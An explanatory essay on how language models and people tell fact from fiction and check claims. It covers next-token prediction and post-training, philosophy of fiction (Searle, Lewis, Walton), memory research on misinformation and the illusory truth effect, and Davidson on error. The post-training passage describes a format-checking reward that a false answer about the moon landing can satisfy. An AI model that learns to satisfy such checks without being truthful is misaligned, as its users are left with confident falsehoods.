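# How people and language models differ in telling fact from fiction and checking what is true

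## The question, and what a language model does

A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict the next piece of a text. Every chatbot like ChatGPT is built on one. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reported in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that at least 700 million people were using the leading systems each week by early 2026. People ask these systems about medicine, law and history. Their training text includes encyclopedias and textbooks, but also novels, nursery rhymes, honest mistakes and lies. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether anything in the model distinguishes between them.

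Murray Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, approached the matter through three prompts, a prompt being the text that someone gives a model to continue. They are "The first person to walk on the Moon was", "Twinkle twinkle" and "After the ring was destroyed, Frodo Baggins returned to". A model will most likely continue them with "Neil Armstrong", "little star" and "the Shire". (Shanahan, who works at Imperial College London, published a revised version in *Communications of the ACM* in February 2024.)

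A person understands each of those answers differently. Armstrong was a real man and the Moon is a real object, so "Buzz Aldrin" would be false whatever anyone had written. Frodo and the Shire exist only in Tolkien's novels, so "Mordor" would be wrong about a book, and a person would check it by opening the book. As Shanahan remarks, there is no point in looking for Frodo's descendants in Surrey. The star in the rhyme is hardly even a fictional object, and "little star" can be right or wrong only about which words come next in the verse.

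On Shanahan's account, the model always works out which words are likely to follow, given the statistics of human writing. That is more or less what the person asking about the rhyme wanted to know. The person asking about the Moon had a different question, but it has the same answer because so many people have written down the true sentence.

### From a prompt to an answer

*Speech and Language Processing*, a university textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), traces how a language model processes the question of who wrote *The Origin of Species*. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and replaces each token with its number in a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary typically has 50,000 to 200,000 entries, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a guide for researchers who use these models. The model then converts each number into a vector, a list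 of hundreds or thousands of values that training has adjusted so that tokens with similar uses have similar lists. The vectors pass through many layers of arithmetic, and the last layer gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next, which should be high for "Charles" after this question.

The software picks a token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again. After it adds "Charles", "Darwin" becomes very likely as the next token. The software repeats these steps until it picks a token that marks the end of the response.

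The textbook illustrates the probabilities with a line from fiction, the dolphins' farewell in Douglas Adams's comic novels. After "So long and thanks for", the illustrative figures are 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that". A program that always took the most probable token would produce dull, repetitive text, as Barolo explains, so most systems draw at random according to the probabilities, after adjusting them with a setting called temperature. The adjustment raises each probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.5, "all" rises to 0.58 and "that" falls to 0.02. At a temperature of 2, they are 0.35 and 0.15. Systems draw tokens in the same way when they answer factual questions. If a wrong name has a probability of 8 percent, then at a temperature of 1 it will appear about one time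 in twelve, in a sentence that reads as smoothly as it would with the right name.

The probabilities come from training. The network receives a stretch of real text and produces probabilities for the next token. The training program compares these with the token that actually comes next, then changes the network's weights slightly to make that token more probable after the same text. Weights are the adjustable numbers inside the network, and one model that Meta released has 405 billion of them. The penalty is usually minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave the actual token. With the figures above, the penalty is 0.82 if the text continues with "all" and 2.53 if it continues with "that".

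The correct prediction is whatever the author wrote. Hoaxes and almanacs supply the same kind of target, and the penalty doesn't depend on whether the text is true. The network still learns about the world, because it needs some knowledge to predict text well. Jurafsky and Martin list gaps that a model has to fill, including the square root of 4 and the author of *A Room of One's Own*. To fill such gaps well over trillions of tokens, a model has to learn some arithmetic and some literary history.

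### Base model, assistant, system

People use "language model" to mean several different things, and the answer to the question about truth depends on which one they mean.

The training just described produces a base model, which only continues text. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a handbook on the later stages of training, describes such a model as continuing the user's text rather than answering it. Jurafsky and Martin reprint two failures from early work on GPT, OpenAI's series of models. Asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences, the model wrote "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old." Asked to translate "The small dog" into French, it wrote an English sentence in which the small dog crossed the road. It would be odd to call these outputs false. A request like the one about the moon landing might well appear in a list of similar requests, where it would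 be followed by another request.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers first train it on tens or hundreds of thousands of instructions paired with good responses, still by next-token prediction. They then take pairs of answers to the same prompt and adjust the model toward the answer preferred by people, or by another model standing in for them. Raters can reward accuracy, but the answer they prefer may still be false. In one pair from the textbook, the question is whether ketchup is a smoothie, given that tomatoes count as fruit. The rejected answer is just "Yes," while the preferred one contains an admission of ignorance followed by the false claim that Americans call every processed food that comes in a bottle a smoothie.

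Finally, a program replaces the raters in scoring the model's answers. The model might get a schoolbook problem about how much birdseed a man needs for December, January and February at a cup a day, and it earns a reward if it answers 90 cups. This rewards the model for being right. But developers also use the method to teach models to follow formatting rules, and a false answer can then earn the reward. One sample exercise asks whether the government made up the moon landing and requires the reply to contain "My answer is yes," "My answer is no" or "My answer is maybe." The program checks only that the reply contains one of these phrases, so any of the three will pass.

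On the view Shanahan took in 2022, all this changes little, because the model still predicts likely words, though now they are words that raters would approve of. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), writing for Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, offer a richer description in *The Persona Selection Model*. They propose that a model learns to simulate many different characters in its first training, and that post-training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. They liken the Assistant to a character in a story that the model generates. If they are right, people who ask a chatbot for facts are asking something like a fictional character whose traits include telling the truth about the real world.

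A system is the model together with what surrounds it. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software. The difference matters when somebody asks for today's weather in Vienna, which is Barolo's example. A model on its own can produce a plausible forecast or, if post-training has prepared it for such cases, a statement that it cannot help. In a system with the right tool, the model can instead produce a short structured request that names a weather service and a city. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the text that the model is continuing. The model is still predicting tokens, and Jurafsky and Martin treat tool requests as further tokens that it can generate, but the text it continues now includes information based on actual weather measurements.

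Chatbots are much stronger now than they were in 2022. In 2025, as Bengio and colleagues recount, AI systems solved problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad at the level of a human gold medalist. By early 2026, agents (systems that plan and use tools over many steps) could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. Models have since gone well past both levels. For the August 2026 edition of their textbook, Jurafsky and Martin had Claude Opus 5 suggest exercises and look for errors in the first eight chapters, including the pages that explain next-token prediction. These abilities do not refute Shanahan, who called the models' capabilities remarkable from the start.

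### The thesis, and three questions

Shanahan's thesis concerns the bare model, without a chat program or tools around it. Shanahan wrote that such a model has "no notion of truth or falsehood" because it cannot use those concepts as people do. People can check a claim by looking for themselves, opening a reference book or asking someone who knows. The bare model can do none of this, because it is a function that turns a sequence of tokens into probabilities. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) later rejected the reading that a chatbot is *just* a next-token predictor and therefore could never have beliefs. Shanahan ranked systems from the bare model through the simple chatbot to models that take in images, use tools or control a robot, and argued that the word "belief" needs fewer caveats at each step.

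Other writers have put the thesis more strongly. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, wrote in Scientific American in May 2026 (*What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*) that a model cannot represent truth, revise beliefs or check its output against the world. The reason given in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) is that a model draws true and false continuations from the same probability distribution, and nothing in the algorithm distinguishes them. According to that paper, search and other tools make a system "more convincing rather than more knowing." *Language Without Propositions* (2026), a philosophical preprint, similarly argues that current models hallucinate, or present false statements as fact, because they have no internal representation of propositions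 as things that can be true or false.

There are two claims here, and they need different evidence. Whether a model has the means to use a concept of truth depends on what it can do, and therefore on what its developers have connected it to. Whether anything inside it separates true statements from false ones depends on the contents of the network. Shanahan made this second claim too, writing in 2022 that the mechanisms inside a model "cannot in themselves be sensitive to the truth" of what it predicts. But this does not follow from the fact that every answer leaves the network as a set of probabilities. A person answering the three prompts aloud also produces every answer in the same way, by moving the lips and tongue, and that does not show that the person treats fact and fiction alike. The computation that produces the probabilities may or may not treat Armstrong and Frodo alike, and researchers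 can test this by taking measurements inside the network.

It helps to ask three questions separately. The first is whether the model distinguishes fact from fiction. There is some reason to expect that it does, because a good predictor has to respond to context. For example, after a chapter of H. G. Wells's *The First Men in the Moon*, "Neil Armstrong" is a poor guess at who is walking on the Moon. But a falsehood is harder to recognize than a novel, because a lie can read exactly like an honest report.

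Another question is whether the model can check a claim, that is, compare it with something that could show it to be wrong. The answer depends mostly on whether one means the base model, the assistant or the system. A system with a weather service attached can routinely look up the Vienna forecast, which a model on its own cannot do, but the system may not notice when the figure it fetches is wrong.

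A third question is whether anyone should trust the answers, which is separate from whether the source can tell fact from fiction or check what is true. A swindler can do both and still deceive people. Nobody thinks a printed almanac has a notion of truth, but people have good reason to rely on it because they know something about how its editors work and how rarely it is wrong.

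## Fiction, falsehood, and how people keep them apart from fact

A person who says that Frodo went home to the Shire is neither lying nor mistaken, although Frodo never existed. Cognitive scientists describe such information as decoupled from the real world. *Memory of Fictional Information* (Gander, Szita and colleagues, 2023) defines this as information that nobody is supposed to judge against the real world, and for which it doesn't matter whether the things described exist. The definition covers novels and films, but also children's pretend games, role-playing, daydreams, and jokes in which two people keep up a pretense together. Fictional information doesn't need a story, so imagining a new animal counts even if the animal never does anything.

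Lies differ from fiction because a liar wants somebody to believe something about the real world. An honest mistake, such as a wrong date in a history book, isn't fiction either, because the historian meant to give the right date. Idealized scientific models are less obvious, but Gander and colleagues don't count them as fiction because they are about real things. A physics student who calculates the path of a ball as if there were no air knows that there is air, but will have to change the calculation if real balls land somewhere else. Myths are harder to place. In *Taking the unreal seriously* (2023), Gander, Szita and colleagues left open whether fiction, magic, religion and myth belong under one concept, and suggested that some cultures may draw the line between real and unreal more sharply than others.

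On this definition, the same information can be fictional for one person and not for another, depending on what the person remembering it believes. When parents tell a four-year-old that Santa Claus came in the night, they know that Santa is made up, but the child believes them, so for the child it is a false claim about the real world. Finding out the truth doesn't by itself turn Santa into fiction. People sometimes have a vivid memory of an event, learn that it never happened, and from then on regard the memory as false. Gander and colleagues distinguish this from fiction, where truth was never at issue. An older child who finds out about Santa could similarly regard him as a lie that adults told, and would still have to learn to see him as a fictional character like Frodo.

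### What a novelist does

A sentence in a novel can look exactly like a statement of fact. The philosopher John Searle (1975) examined the difference in *The Logical Status of Fictional Discourse* by comparing a *New York Times* report with the opening of Iris Murdoch's novel *The Red and the Green*. In the report, government officials reject one of President Nixon's ideas about property taxes. In the novel, a second lieutenant named Andrew Chase-White potters in a garden near Dublin on a Sunday in April 1916, pleased to have ten more days without horses.

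The reporter made an assertion, and Searle lists four rules for assertions. Speakers commit themselves to the truth of what they say and to believing it, they must be able to give evidence or reasons for it, and it must not be obvious to everyone present. Critics can therefore fault the report as false, insincere, unsupported or pointless. None of these complaints applies to Murdoch, because she never vouched for the truth of what she wrote. This would be so even if some lieutenant really did have those thoughts in a garden near Dublin that April.

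Searle concluded that Murdoch was pretending to make assertions, in an innocent sense of "pretending." A man who pretends to be Nixon to get past the Secret Service is deceiving people, but novelists pretend the way someone playing Nixon in charades does, without deceiving anyone. They can do this because writers and readers share conventions that suspend the ordinary rules connecting words to the world. These conventions don't change what the words mean, so "red" still means red in "Little Red Riding Hood." Lying requires no such conventions, because a liar breaks a rule of assertion, and anyone who understands a rule understands what it would be to break it. Searle wrote that a novel would seem to be merely a lie to somebody who had never learned the conventions of fiction.

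It follows that no feature of the wording makes a text fiction. Murdoch's opening could stand word for word in the biography of a real lieutenant, and there it would be an assertion. For Searle, the author's intention settles the matter. Readers can still guess well, of course. Dragons and "once upon a time" are excellent clues, and a language model can learn to use them too. But they are clues to an intention that lies outside the text, and a novelist who imitates a newspaper report can leave them all out. (Some writers apply the idea of pretense to chatbots, and regard everything they produce as a kind of fiction.)

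Other philosophers think that telling a story is a distinct speech act, like asking or promising. Searle rejected this because he thought the act a speaker performs with a sentence depends on the sentence's meaning. For example, "John can run the mile" is a statement, and "Can John run the mile?" is a question. If novelists performed a special act with their sentences, those sentences would need special meanings, and readers would have to relearn the language. This argument is not conclusive, because "I will be there at six" can be a prediction, a promise or a threat without any change in what the words mean, so perhaps it can also be a piece of storytelling.

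Pretense alone doesn't make a text fiction either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a newspaper article that attacks a political position with relentless irony. The writer only pretends to assert many of the sentences, but the article is nonfiction, probably because the writer is using the pretense to make a claim about the real world and will have to defend that claim.

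### What is true in a story

Searle's account explains what Arthur Conan Doyle did when he wrote about Sherlock Holmes, but not what readers do when they later talk about Holmes and get things right or wrong. *Telling the Tale*, a philosophy essay that Cambridge University Press put online in 2020, opens with an example. On a general knowledge test, the correct answer to "Sherlock Holmes lived on Baker Street, true or false?" is "true." But if a naive tourist outside Baker Street station asks whether it is true, the correct answer is no, because Holmes is a fictional character.

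In *Truth in fiction*, David Lewis (1978) proposed that such sentences often carry an unspoken prefix, "In the Sherlock Holmes stories." The prefix makes the sentence a true claim about some books rather than a false claim about London. The person taking the test supplies the prefix, but the tourist has left it off.

Lewis also explained when the sentence with the prefix is true, using possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might have been. Something is true in the Holmes stories if it holds in all the worlds that differ least from the actual world, among those where someone tells the stories as known fact. This explains how readers know things that Doyle never wrote down. For example, Holmes lives nearer to Paddington Station than to Waterloo, because Baker Street is nearer to Paddington in the actual London, and a world with a rearranged London would differ from ours for no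 reason. Similarly, the Easter Rising broke out in Dublin on April 24, 1916, so it is true in Murdoch's novel from the first page that a rebellion is days or weeks away, though Chase-White doesn't know it.

The phrase "told as known fact" answers an objection from the philosopher Saul Kripke. If a real detective had, by pure coincidence, done everything in Doyle's books, the books would still be fiction. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Truth in Fiction"*, replied that the telling is also part of the story, and that this part would still be false because the stories did not come from someone who knew about the detective's deeds.

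Facts that nobody had in mind pose a harder problem. *Common Belief and Make-Believe* cites "The Adventure of the Speckled Band," in which Holmes announces that a viper killed the victim after climbing a bell rope. A zoologist named Gans objected that vipers can't climb ropes. In the worlds most like ours, then, either the snake arrived by some other route or Holmes failed to solve the case, and neither seems right. The paper also describes a story imagined by the philosopher Kendall Walton, from a culture in which everyone believes that the earth is flat and that ships can fall off the edge. Some mariners sail very far out, and the text never mentions the shape of the earth. In the worlds most like ours, they are in no danger of falling off, and that lack of danger would ruin the story.

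Lewis had a second version of the analysis for such cases. It keeps the worlds that differ least from the world as the story's original community believed it to be. On this version, the mariners are in danger, and Holmes is right about the viper if Doyle's public took it for granted that snakes can climb ropes. So readers may need to know what that community wrongly believed to work out what is true in a story.

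Stories, unlike the real world, can also contradict themselves. Watson's war wound is in his shoulder in one story and in his leg in another. Lewis at first counted as true only what holds in every consistent fragment of the stories, but this rule excludes things that the text explicitly states. He later preferred to count whatever holds in at least one consistent fragment. Under that rule, it is true in the stories that the wound is in Watson's shoulder and also true that it is in his leg, but not that he has wounds in both, because he has only one wound. A historian who found the same discrepancy in two real army records would conclude that one of them was wrong.

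Walton approached fiction from the audience's side. On Walton's account, a work of fiction is a prop in a game of make-believe, and what is true in the work is what the game prescribes that its players imagine. Someone who pictures Holmes as a retired sailor in Cornwall has stopped playing Doyle's game. "True in the story" therefore means something closer to "to be imagined" and isn't a kind of truth. Through his papers, Walton persuaded Lewis that the storyteller's pretense is only part of a larger game, in which the storyteller pretends to pass on history and the audience pretends to learn it.

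This suits Santa Claus better than an account based on one author and one text. People learn about Santa from songs, cards, films and parents, and those who play along combine these sources, much as historians combine theirs. Lewis made the same point about dragons, whose habits readers learn from many tales. When a child believes in Santa, only the parents know it is a game. The same words that would be pretense with a child who was playing along then deceive the child, just as Searle's man deceives the Secret Service.

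A historical novel is more difficult because readers have reason both to imagine and to believe. Readers of Murdoch's book should imagine Chase-White, and they may reasonably believe what they read about Dublin in 1916. Knowing that the book is fiction doesn't help them decide whether to believe a particular sentence. Gander and colleagues treat a novel as a hierarchy of events, the people in them, and those people's traits, each of which can be real or invented. Lewis explained why readers believe some of these parts. Readers and author may have an understanding that the fiction will not depart from what the author takes to be the truth on general questions. But authors can be wrong, or can abuse the understanding to deceive people. Lewis also warned that some falsehoods "need only be stated to be believed" when readers have stored up enough misleading evidence.

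### Three ways to remember that something is fiction

These conventions are easiest to follow while someone is reading the book or watching the play, because the cover says "Fairy Tales" or the actors are standing on a stage. People can still make mistakes then, as some listeners did in 1938 when they took Orson Welles's radio play *War of the Worlds* for news during the broadcast. More often, people need to sort fact from fiction long afterward, when they have only their memory to go on.

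A memory itself gives people little help in telling whether it came from fact or fiction. People can often tell whether they locked the front door or only imagined doing so, because memories of real actions tend to contain more sights, sounds and feelings. But fiction also involves real perceptions and actions. Readers see print whether they are reading a news story or a short story, and a child who throws a stone in a pretend battle really does throw it. Gander and colleagues reviewed studies which found that memories of factual and fictional stories were about equally clear and visually detailed, so they proposed three mechanisms that people could use to tell the two apart.

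One way to tell whether a memory comes from fact or fiction is to reason from its content. Brooms don't fly, so a memory of a flying broom must come from fiction. This works even when people have forgotten where the memory came from. It takes slow, conscious thought at the time of remembering, so distraction at that point should make people worse at it. Distraction during the original reading should make no difference, as long as the content was stored. Reasoning from content fails with realistic fiction, such as Chase-White's garden or a terrorist attack in a well-researched spy novel, because nothing in it conflicts with what people know of the world.

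People also tell fiction from fact by tracing a memory to its source, which psychologists call source monitoring. Sometimes they do this quickly and without awareness, using whatever memory holds about how and where they got the information. At other times they do it deliberately. They may remember the armchair where they read a certain novel and conclude that a character is from that novel. Deliberate monitoring is slow, and distraction while remembering impairs it. Distraction while reading impairs both kinds, because it leaves less information about the source in memory.

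People can attribute a memory to the wrong source, and after encountering a piece of information many times, they may not connect it with any particular source. Even remembering the source correctly may not tell them whether the information is true. A reader who remembers that King Edward's Horse, the lieutenant's regiment, came from Murdoch's novel still doesn't know whether the regiment existed. The reader also has to know that the source was fiction.

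Adults know that Santa Claus and unicorns are fictional, even though a man with a white beard and a red coat could exist, a horse with a horn isn't physically impossible, and few remember who first told them about Santa Claus. To explain this, Gander and colleagues propose that memory also contains a direct link between each invented thing and the concept of fiction. People form the link without noticing when they learn about the thing, and using it later is fast and takes almost no effort. Because each item has its own link, a reader can store Dublin as real and Chase-White as invented, though both came from one sentence. But if the reader wasn't paying attention, the link may be weak or missing. Gander and colleagues hold that people take information to be factual unless something marks it as fictional, so they later mistake an unmarked invention for a fact.

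These are hypotheses, and only source monitoring had appeared in earlier research on the subject. "A link to the concept of fiction" may merely redescribe the fact that people know unicorns are fictional, but the idea gains content from its predictions. For example, if people learn new facts and fictions from several sources, how well they remember where each came from should be unrelated to how well they remember which were made up. A distracting task during remembering should interfere with reasoning about content but not affect the links.

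### How children learn the difference

Children start to pretend at about 12 months, and their pretend play becomes more complex between the ages of three and five. By two they begin to use words such as "real" and "pretend," according to a review by Li, Liu and colleagues (2019) in *Reality Status Judgments of Real and Fantastical Events in Children's Prefrontal Cortex*. Some three-year-olds think that the objects on a television screen are inside the set, and preschoolers may believe that actors really feel the emotions they portray. But children of five and under also tend to assume that everything on television is made up, and young four-year-olds often deny that real events in videos could happen in real life. They seem to judge the content against their own experience, which is still limited at that age.

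Li and colleagues tested 16 children, who were six and a half on average, and 19 adults. Each person watched 40 clips of about four seconds from cartoon series and answered a question after each one, such as whether two people could take a boat ride in real life. The children were about as accurate as the adults but took longer to answer, averaging 1.95 seconds against 0.85. The children took 2.34 seconds for events that can really happen and 1.57 for fantastical ones, while the adults took about the same time for both. The experiment was small, and the researchers lost three children's answers, so it could easily have missed a modest difference in accuracy. The difference in speed is much clearer, and it fits the idea that six-year-olds still work out answers that adults can mostly remember.

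Source monitoring also takes years to develop. It begins at about three, and children keep attributing information to the wrong source until about five, according to earlier work cited by Kandemirci, Theakston and colleagues (2023) in *Does evidentiality support source monitoring and false belief understanding?* They studied whether language might help. Turkish speakers describing a past event have to choose a verb ending that shows how they know about it. "Babam eve geldi" means "My father came home, and I saw it," while "Babam eve gelmiş" means "My father came home, and I heard about it or worked it out." In English, adding a word like "apparently" is optional.

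The study included 100 three- and four-year-olds from Turkey and the UK. Among the Turkish-speaking children, those who were better at using the ending for witnessed events were also better at keeping track of sources, which in turn predicted a better understanding that other people can hold false beliefs. The English-speaking children showed no link between keeping track of sources and understanding false beliefs. This suggests that regular practice at naming one's sources may help, but the evidence is correlational. An earlier comparison of English with Korean, which also requires speakers to mark their sources, found no advantage for the Korean-speaking children.

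Gander and colleagues speculate that the link to fiction may also appear early, because forming it takes little knowledge or deliberate reasoning. But what a child links to fiction depends on what the child has learned about the world. A four-year-old may understand pretending and still not apply the concept to Santa.

### Believing a story's mistakes

There is evidence that people read fiction differently from fact, and that this affects what they remember. Readers who think a text comes from a newspaper tend to read it faster and remember the events better, while readers who think it comes from a novel remember more of the exact wording. But newspapers and novels differ in many ways besides truth. In *When Fiction Is Just as Real as Fact*, Hartung, Withers and colleagues (2017) therefore kept the texts the same and changed only the introduction. Each participant read one of four Dutch short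 stories, about 340 to 880 words long. Half of the introductions described the author as a columnist who writes about everyday life, "always inspired by a real event." The others described a writer of short fictional stories inspired by imagination.

About 2,100 people took part, and 1,742 remained in the final sample. The introduction made no detectable difference to how long they spent reading, how absorbed they felt or how much they liked the story. It also made no difference when they had to say which of 16 pictures showed events from the story they had read.

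Hartung and colleagues concluded that expectations about genre, such as those that come with a newspaper, matter more than whether a story is true. That is plausible for these stories, which are about private matters such as family photographs, because readers have little reason to care whether the events took place. But the null result is less precise than the sample size suggests. Their statistical model estimated that the introduction changed reading time by 2.5 seconds, with a standard error of 21 seconds, so the data don't exclude a difference of half a minute in either direction. They also didn't ask participants later what they believed, so the experiment can't show whether participants remembered the label.

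The clearest failures appear in what people later believe. Gander and colleagues cite a study in which people knew they were reading fiction but still came to believe that the Atlantic, rather than the Pacific, is the largest ocean. The ocean question comes from an experiment in *Creating illusions of knowledge* (Fazio, Barber and colleagues, 2013). Participants took a general knowledge test. Two weeks later, they read stories that contained errors, such as the claim that Franklin invented the light bulb, and then took another test. They repeated errors from the stories even on questions they had answered correctly the first time, including those they had answered with the highest level of confidence. The effect was as large for facts they had known as for facts they hadn't.

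A wrong answer on a test may not reflect a false belief. Someone might write "Atlantic" because it was the first ocean to come to mind, and take it back when asked to think again. Still, the result casts some doubt on the idea that people can rely on reasoning from content, because these participants answered wrongly even though they knew enough to catch the errors.

Part of the trouble is that readers don't notice when a text conflicts with what they know. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two," although they know that it was Noah. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion. The ocean error works in the same way. In *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion*, Cantor and Marsh (2017) remark that readers often see nothing wrong with a reference to the Atlantic as the largest ocean, yet later show that they know the right answer.

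Readers routinely check plausibility to some extent, even when nobody asks them to. In one kind of experiment, people read a statement word by word and then say whether its last word is spelled correctly. They are slower to answer "yes" when the statement is false, although its truth has nothing to do with the spelling. Abendroth and Richter (2026), in *More than true or false*, gave this task to 84 people, using claims about disputed topics such as biofuel. False claims slowed people down when the claims went against their opinions, but people answered about as quickly after false claims they agreed with as after true ones. A second experiment with 226 people found the same result after accounting for what each person knew about the topic. The automatic check seems to compare a sentence with what the reader already thinks, so it misses false claims that fit the reader's opinions.

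Gander and colleagues argue that beliefs like the one about the Atlantic need not come from confusion about the source. Readers may remember exactly which story mentioned the ocean but not associate that particular claim with fiction. They have little reason to, because the geography in most realistic stories is correct, and readers who treated every background detail as invented would learn nothing from historical novels. The understanding between author and reader that Lewis described lets readers learn facts from fiction, but it also leads them to accept errors.

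### Repetition and labels

Sentences outside stories can have this effect too. Nobody vouches for the statements in a true-or-false quiz, just as nobody vouches for the opening of Murdoch's novel. People still tend to rate a statement as more likely to be true if they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) combined 182 studies from 1977 to 2025, with 31,184 participants. In a typical study, people see statements whose truth they are unlikely to know, and later rate how true some of those statements are, along with new ones.

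The average effect was g = 0.37 (95 percent confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44), where g is the difference between the average ratings for repeated and new statements, divided by the standard deviation of the ratings. If ratings followed bell curves of equal width, a repeated statement would get a higher rating than a new one about 60 percent of the time, instead of 50. This is a small effect, and Ye and colleagues had reduced the estimate to allow for signs that small studies with weak results had gone unpublished. The effect was about as strong for false statements as for true ones. It was smaller for news headlines (g = 0.17), perhaps because people are warier of them. Here too, knowing the right answer offers little protection, as *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (2015) found.

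The usual explanation is that repeated statements are easier to process, and people mistake the ease for a sign of truth. But Mikell and Powell (2025), in *Illusory implications*, found that the effect extends to sentences people haven't seen. One of their pairs began with the statement that no U.S. astronauts had died since the *Challenger* explosion in 1986. The second statement, that the space shuttle *Columbia* disintegrated over Texas in 2003, is true but conflicts with the first. The two share few words or ideas, so seeing one should not make the other much easier or harder to read. In three preregistered experiments with 1,020 participants, seeing a statement still shifted ratings of what it implied or ruled out. This looks more like a change of belief than a feeling of familiarity.

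The effect of repetition depends heavily on what people do when they first see the statements. The average effect was 0.47 when they only read them, but 0.10, which is not reliably different from zero, when they had to judge right away whether each one was true. General warnings that some statements might be false didn't help much. The effect was 0.34 with a warning before the first reading and 0.44 without one, and the difference was not significant once Ye and colleagues accounted for other features of the studies.

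Telling people whether particular statements were true worked better. The effect of repetition averaged 0.43 with no cue about a statement's truth, 0.70 with a cue that it was true, and −0.18 with a cue that it was false. The negative effect means that people rated the repeated statements as less true than new ones. These averages come from studies that also differed in other ways, so the cues may not explain all of the differences between them.

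The kind of cue matters too. Ye and colleagues found that people were less susceptible to repetition if the statement came from a source they knew to be unreliable, or began with words like "it is unlikely that." Corrections also helped, and those given after a delay produced the largest reduction. A "false" label made no reliable difference on average, but that result comes from only five estimates, with an interval from −0.29 to 0.38. At least one earlier experiment found that the label "false" removed the effect of repetition, while a note that fact-checkers disputed the claim did little. Researchers have since studied a similar question in language models by training them on documents labeled as false.

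## How people check a claim

A label such as "false" is only useful if whoever attached it has found out whether the statement is true. Shanahan illustrates how people find out with an example. Alice asks Bob which country is south of Rwanda, and Bob replies, "I think it's Burundi." Bob is often wrong about such things, so Alice also asks a chatbot, which gives the same answer.

Alice can check her belief about Burundi by looking, opening a reference book or asking someone who knows. Shanahan adds that she can also think the matter through or argue it out with others. Each of these methods connects her belief with Burundi in a different way.

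The most direct way to check a claim is to look. Alice could fly to Kigali and travel south until she reaches the border. Donald Davidson's *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective* (2001), a collection of philosophical essays, describes perception as causal. When someone sees that it is snowing, the falling snow causes the belief by acting through the senses. But Alice can't tell by sight alone that the land across the border is Burundi. She needs a compass to find south and a signpost or a border guard to learn the country's name, so even looking depends partly on other people.

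If she opens an atlas instead, the connection is longer. Surveyors measured where the border runs, and a cartographer drew it from their measurements. If the border ran somewhere else, the measurements would have been different, and the map probably would have been too. She could also ask a colleague who grew up in Kigali, whose answer would come from journeys, school lessons and news reports. That answer would depend on where Burundi is, but also on whether the colleague wants to tell Alice the truth.

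Reasoning doesn't give people new observations of the world. Suppose Alice remembers that a friend once drove from Rwanda into Burundi with the morning sun on his left. He must have been heading south, so Bob is right if she remembers correctly. Shanahan points out that logic works the same way whatever the subject. If all squirgles are splonky and Gilfred is a squirgle, then Gilfred is splonky. Logic alone can't tell Alice whether she is reasoning about Africa or Middle-earth, but it can expose a conflict. If Bob believes that Burundi is south of Rwanda, that Rwanda is south of Uganda, and that Burundi is north of Uganda, he has made at least one mistake, and he will need an atlas to find out which belief is wrong.

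The only link between Alice and Bob's argument and the world is the evidence they bring to it, such as a stamp in Bob's passport. *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010) explains why arguing can still help. When people reason about a question, they mostly look for support for what they already think, which makes them overconfident when they reason alone. If two people disagree and both want the right answer, the same habit saves work, because each makes the case for one side and looks for flaws in the other. In a group whose members already agree, nobody looks for the flaws, and their views tend to become more extreme.

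### What makes something a check

The result of a check has to depend on whether the claim is true. If Alice asks Bob whether he is sure, and he would say "yes" in any case, she learns nothing from his answer. Tossing a coin wouldn't help either, because although it can land either way, how it lands has nothing to do with Burundi.

She could also look in Bob's old school notebook, but if Bob learned the wrong country at school, the notebook will contain the same mistake. A check therefore also needs to have different sources of error from the claim. One person can sometimes do such a check alone. Someone who has added up a column of figures from the top can add it again from the bottom, and is unlikely to make the same slip twice. But if they copied a figure wrongly from the receipt, both sums will contain that error, so adding again won't reveal it.

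Finally, Alice has to be willing to change her mind. If she finds a different country in the atlas and goes on believing what she believed before, she hasn't checked her belief. Shanahan thinks that without a general ability to update beliefs in light of evidence, nobody could have beliefs about the shared world.

The evidence doesn't always settle which belief to give up. In an example from Sperber and colleagues, you think Gil is a doctor, and Lucy tells you he is only 22. Hardly anyone qualifies that young, so you have to trust Lucy less or stop believing that Gil is a doctor. You will probably give up whichever belief you hold less firmly. Similarly, if Alice finds Uganda below Rwanda on the page, she may reasonably conclude that she is holding the atlas upside down.

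### The idea of being wrong

People who revise a belief have to be able to think of it as mistaken. Suppose you believe there is a coin in your pocket, but you empty the pocket and find nothing. You are surprised, which for Davidson means more than being startled, because you notice that what you believed isn't true. To notice this, you must have the idea of an objective truth, one that doesn't depend on what you think. Davidson argued that nobody can have beliefs without this idea, and that it comes from communication.

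He explained the second step by comparing it with triangulation, which surveyors use to measure distance. Someone fixed to one spot can tell a tree's direction but not its distance. If he can move, he can sight the tree from both ends of a line of known length and work out the distance. If the line is 100 meters long and makes an angle of 80 degrees with the line of sight at each end, the tree is about 284 meters from the line. In Davidson's version, two people stand at the two ends, and language is the line between them. A child learning the word "cow" reacts to the cow and to the teacher, while the teacher reacts to the cow and to the child. The word is about the cow, rather than the light that strikes the child's eyes, because both of them are reacting to the cow. Once they can talk, they can disagree about what is in the field.

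Davidson admitted he didn't know how to prove that communication is the only source of the idea of error. Kirk Ludwig (2011), in *Triangulation Triangulated*, argued that one person can supply both points of view. For example, a walker thinks she sees a man on a hillside, then goes closer and finds a small withered tree. Men don't turn into trees, so she must have been wrong before. This is a good objection, but it shows only that someone alone would have a use for the idea of error. A defender of Davidson could still ask how she got the idea.

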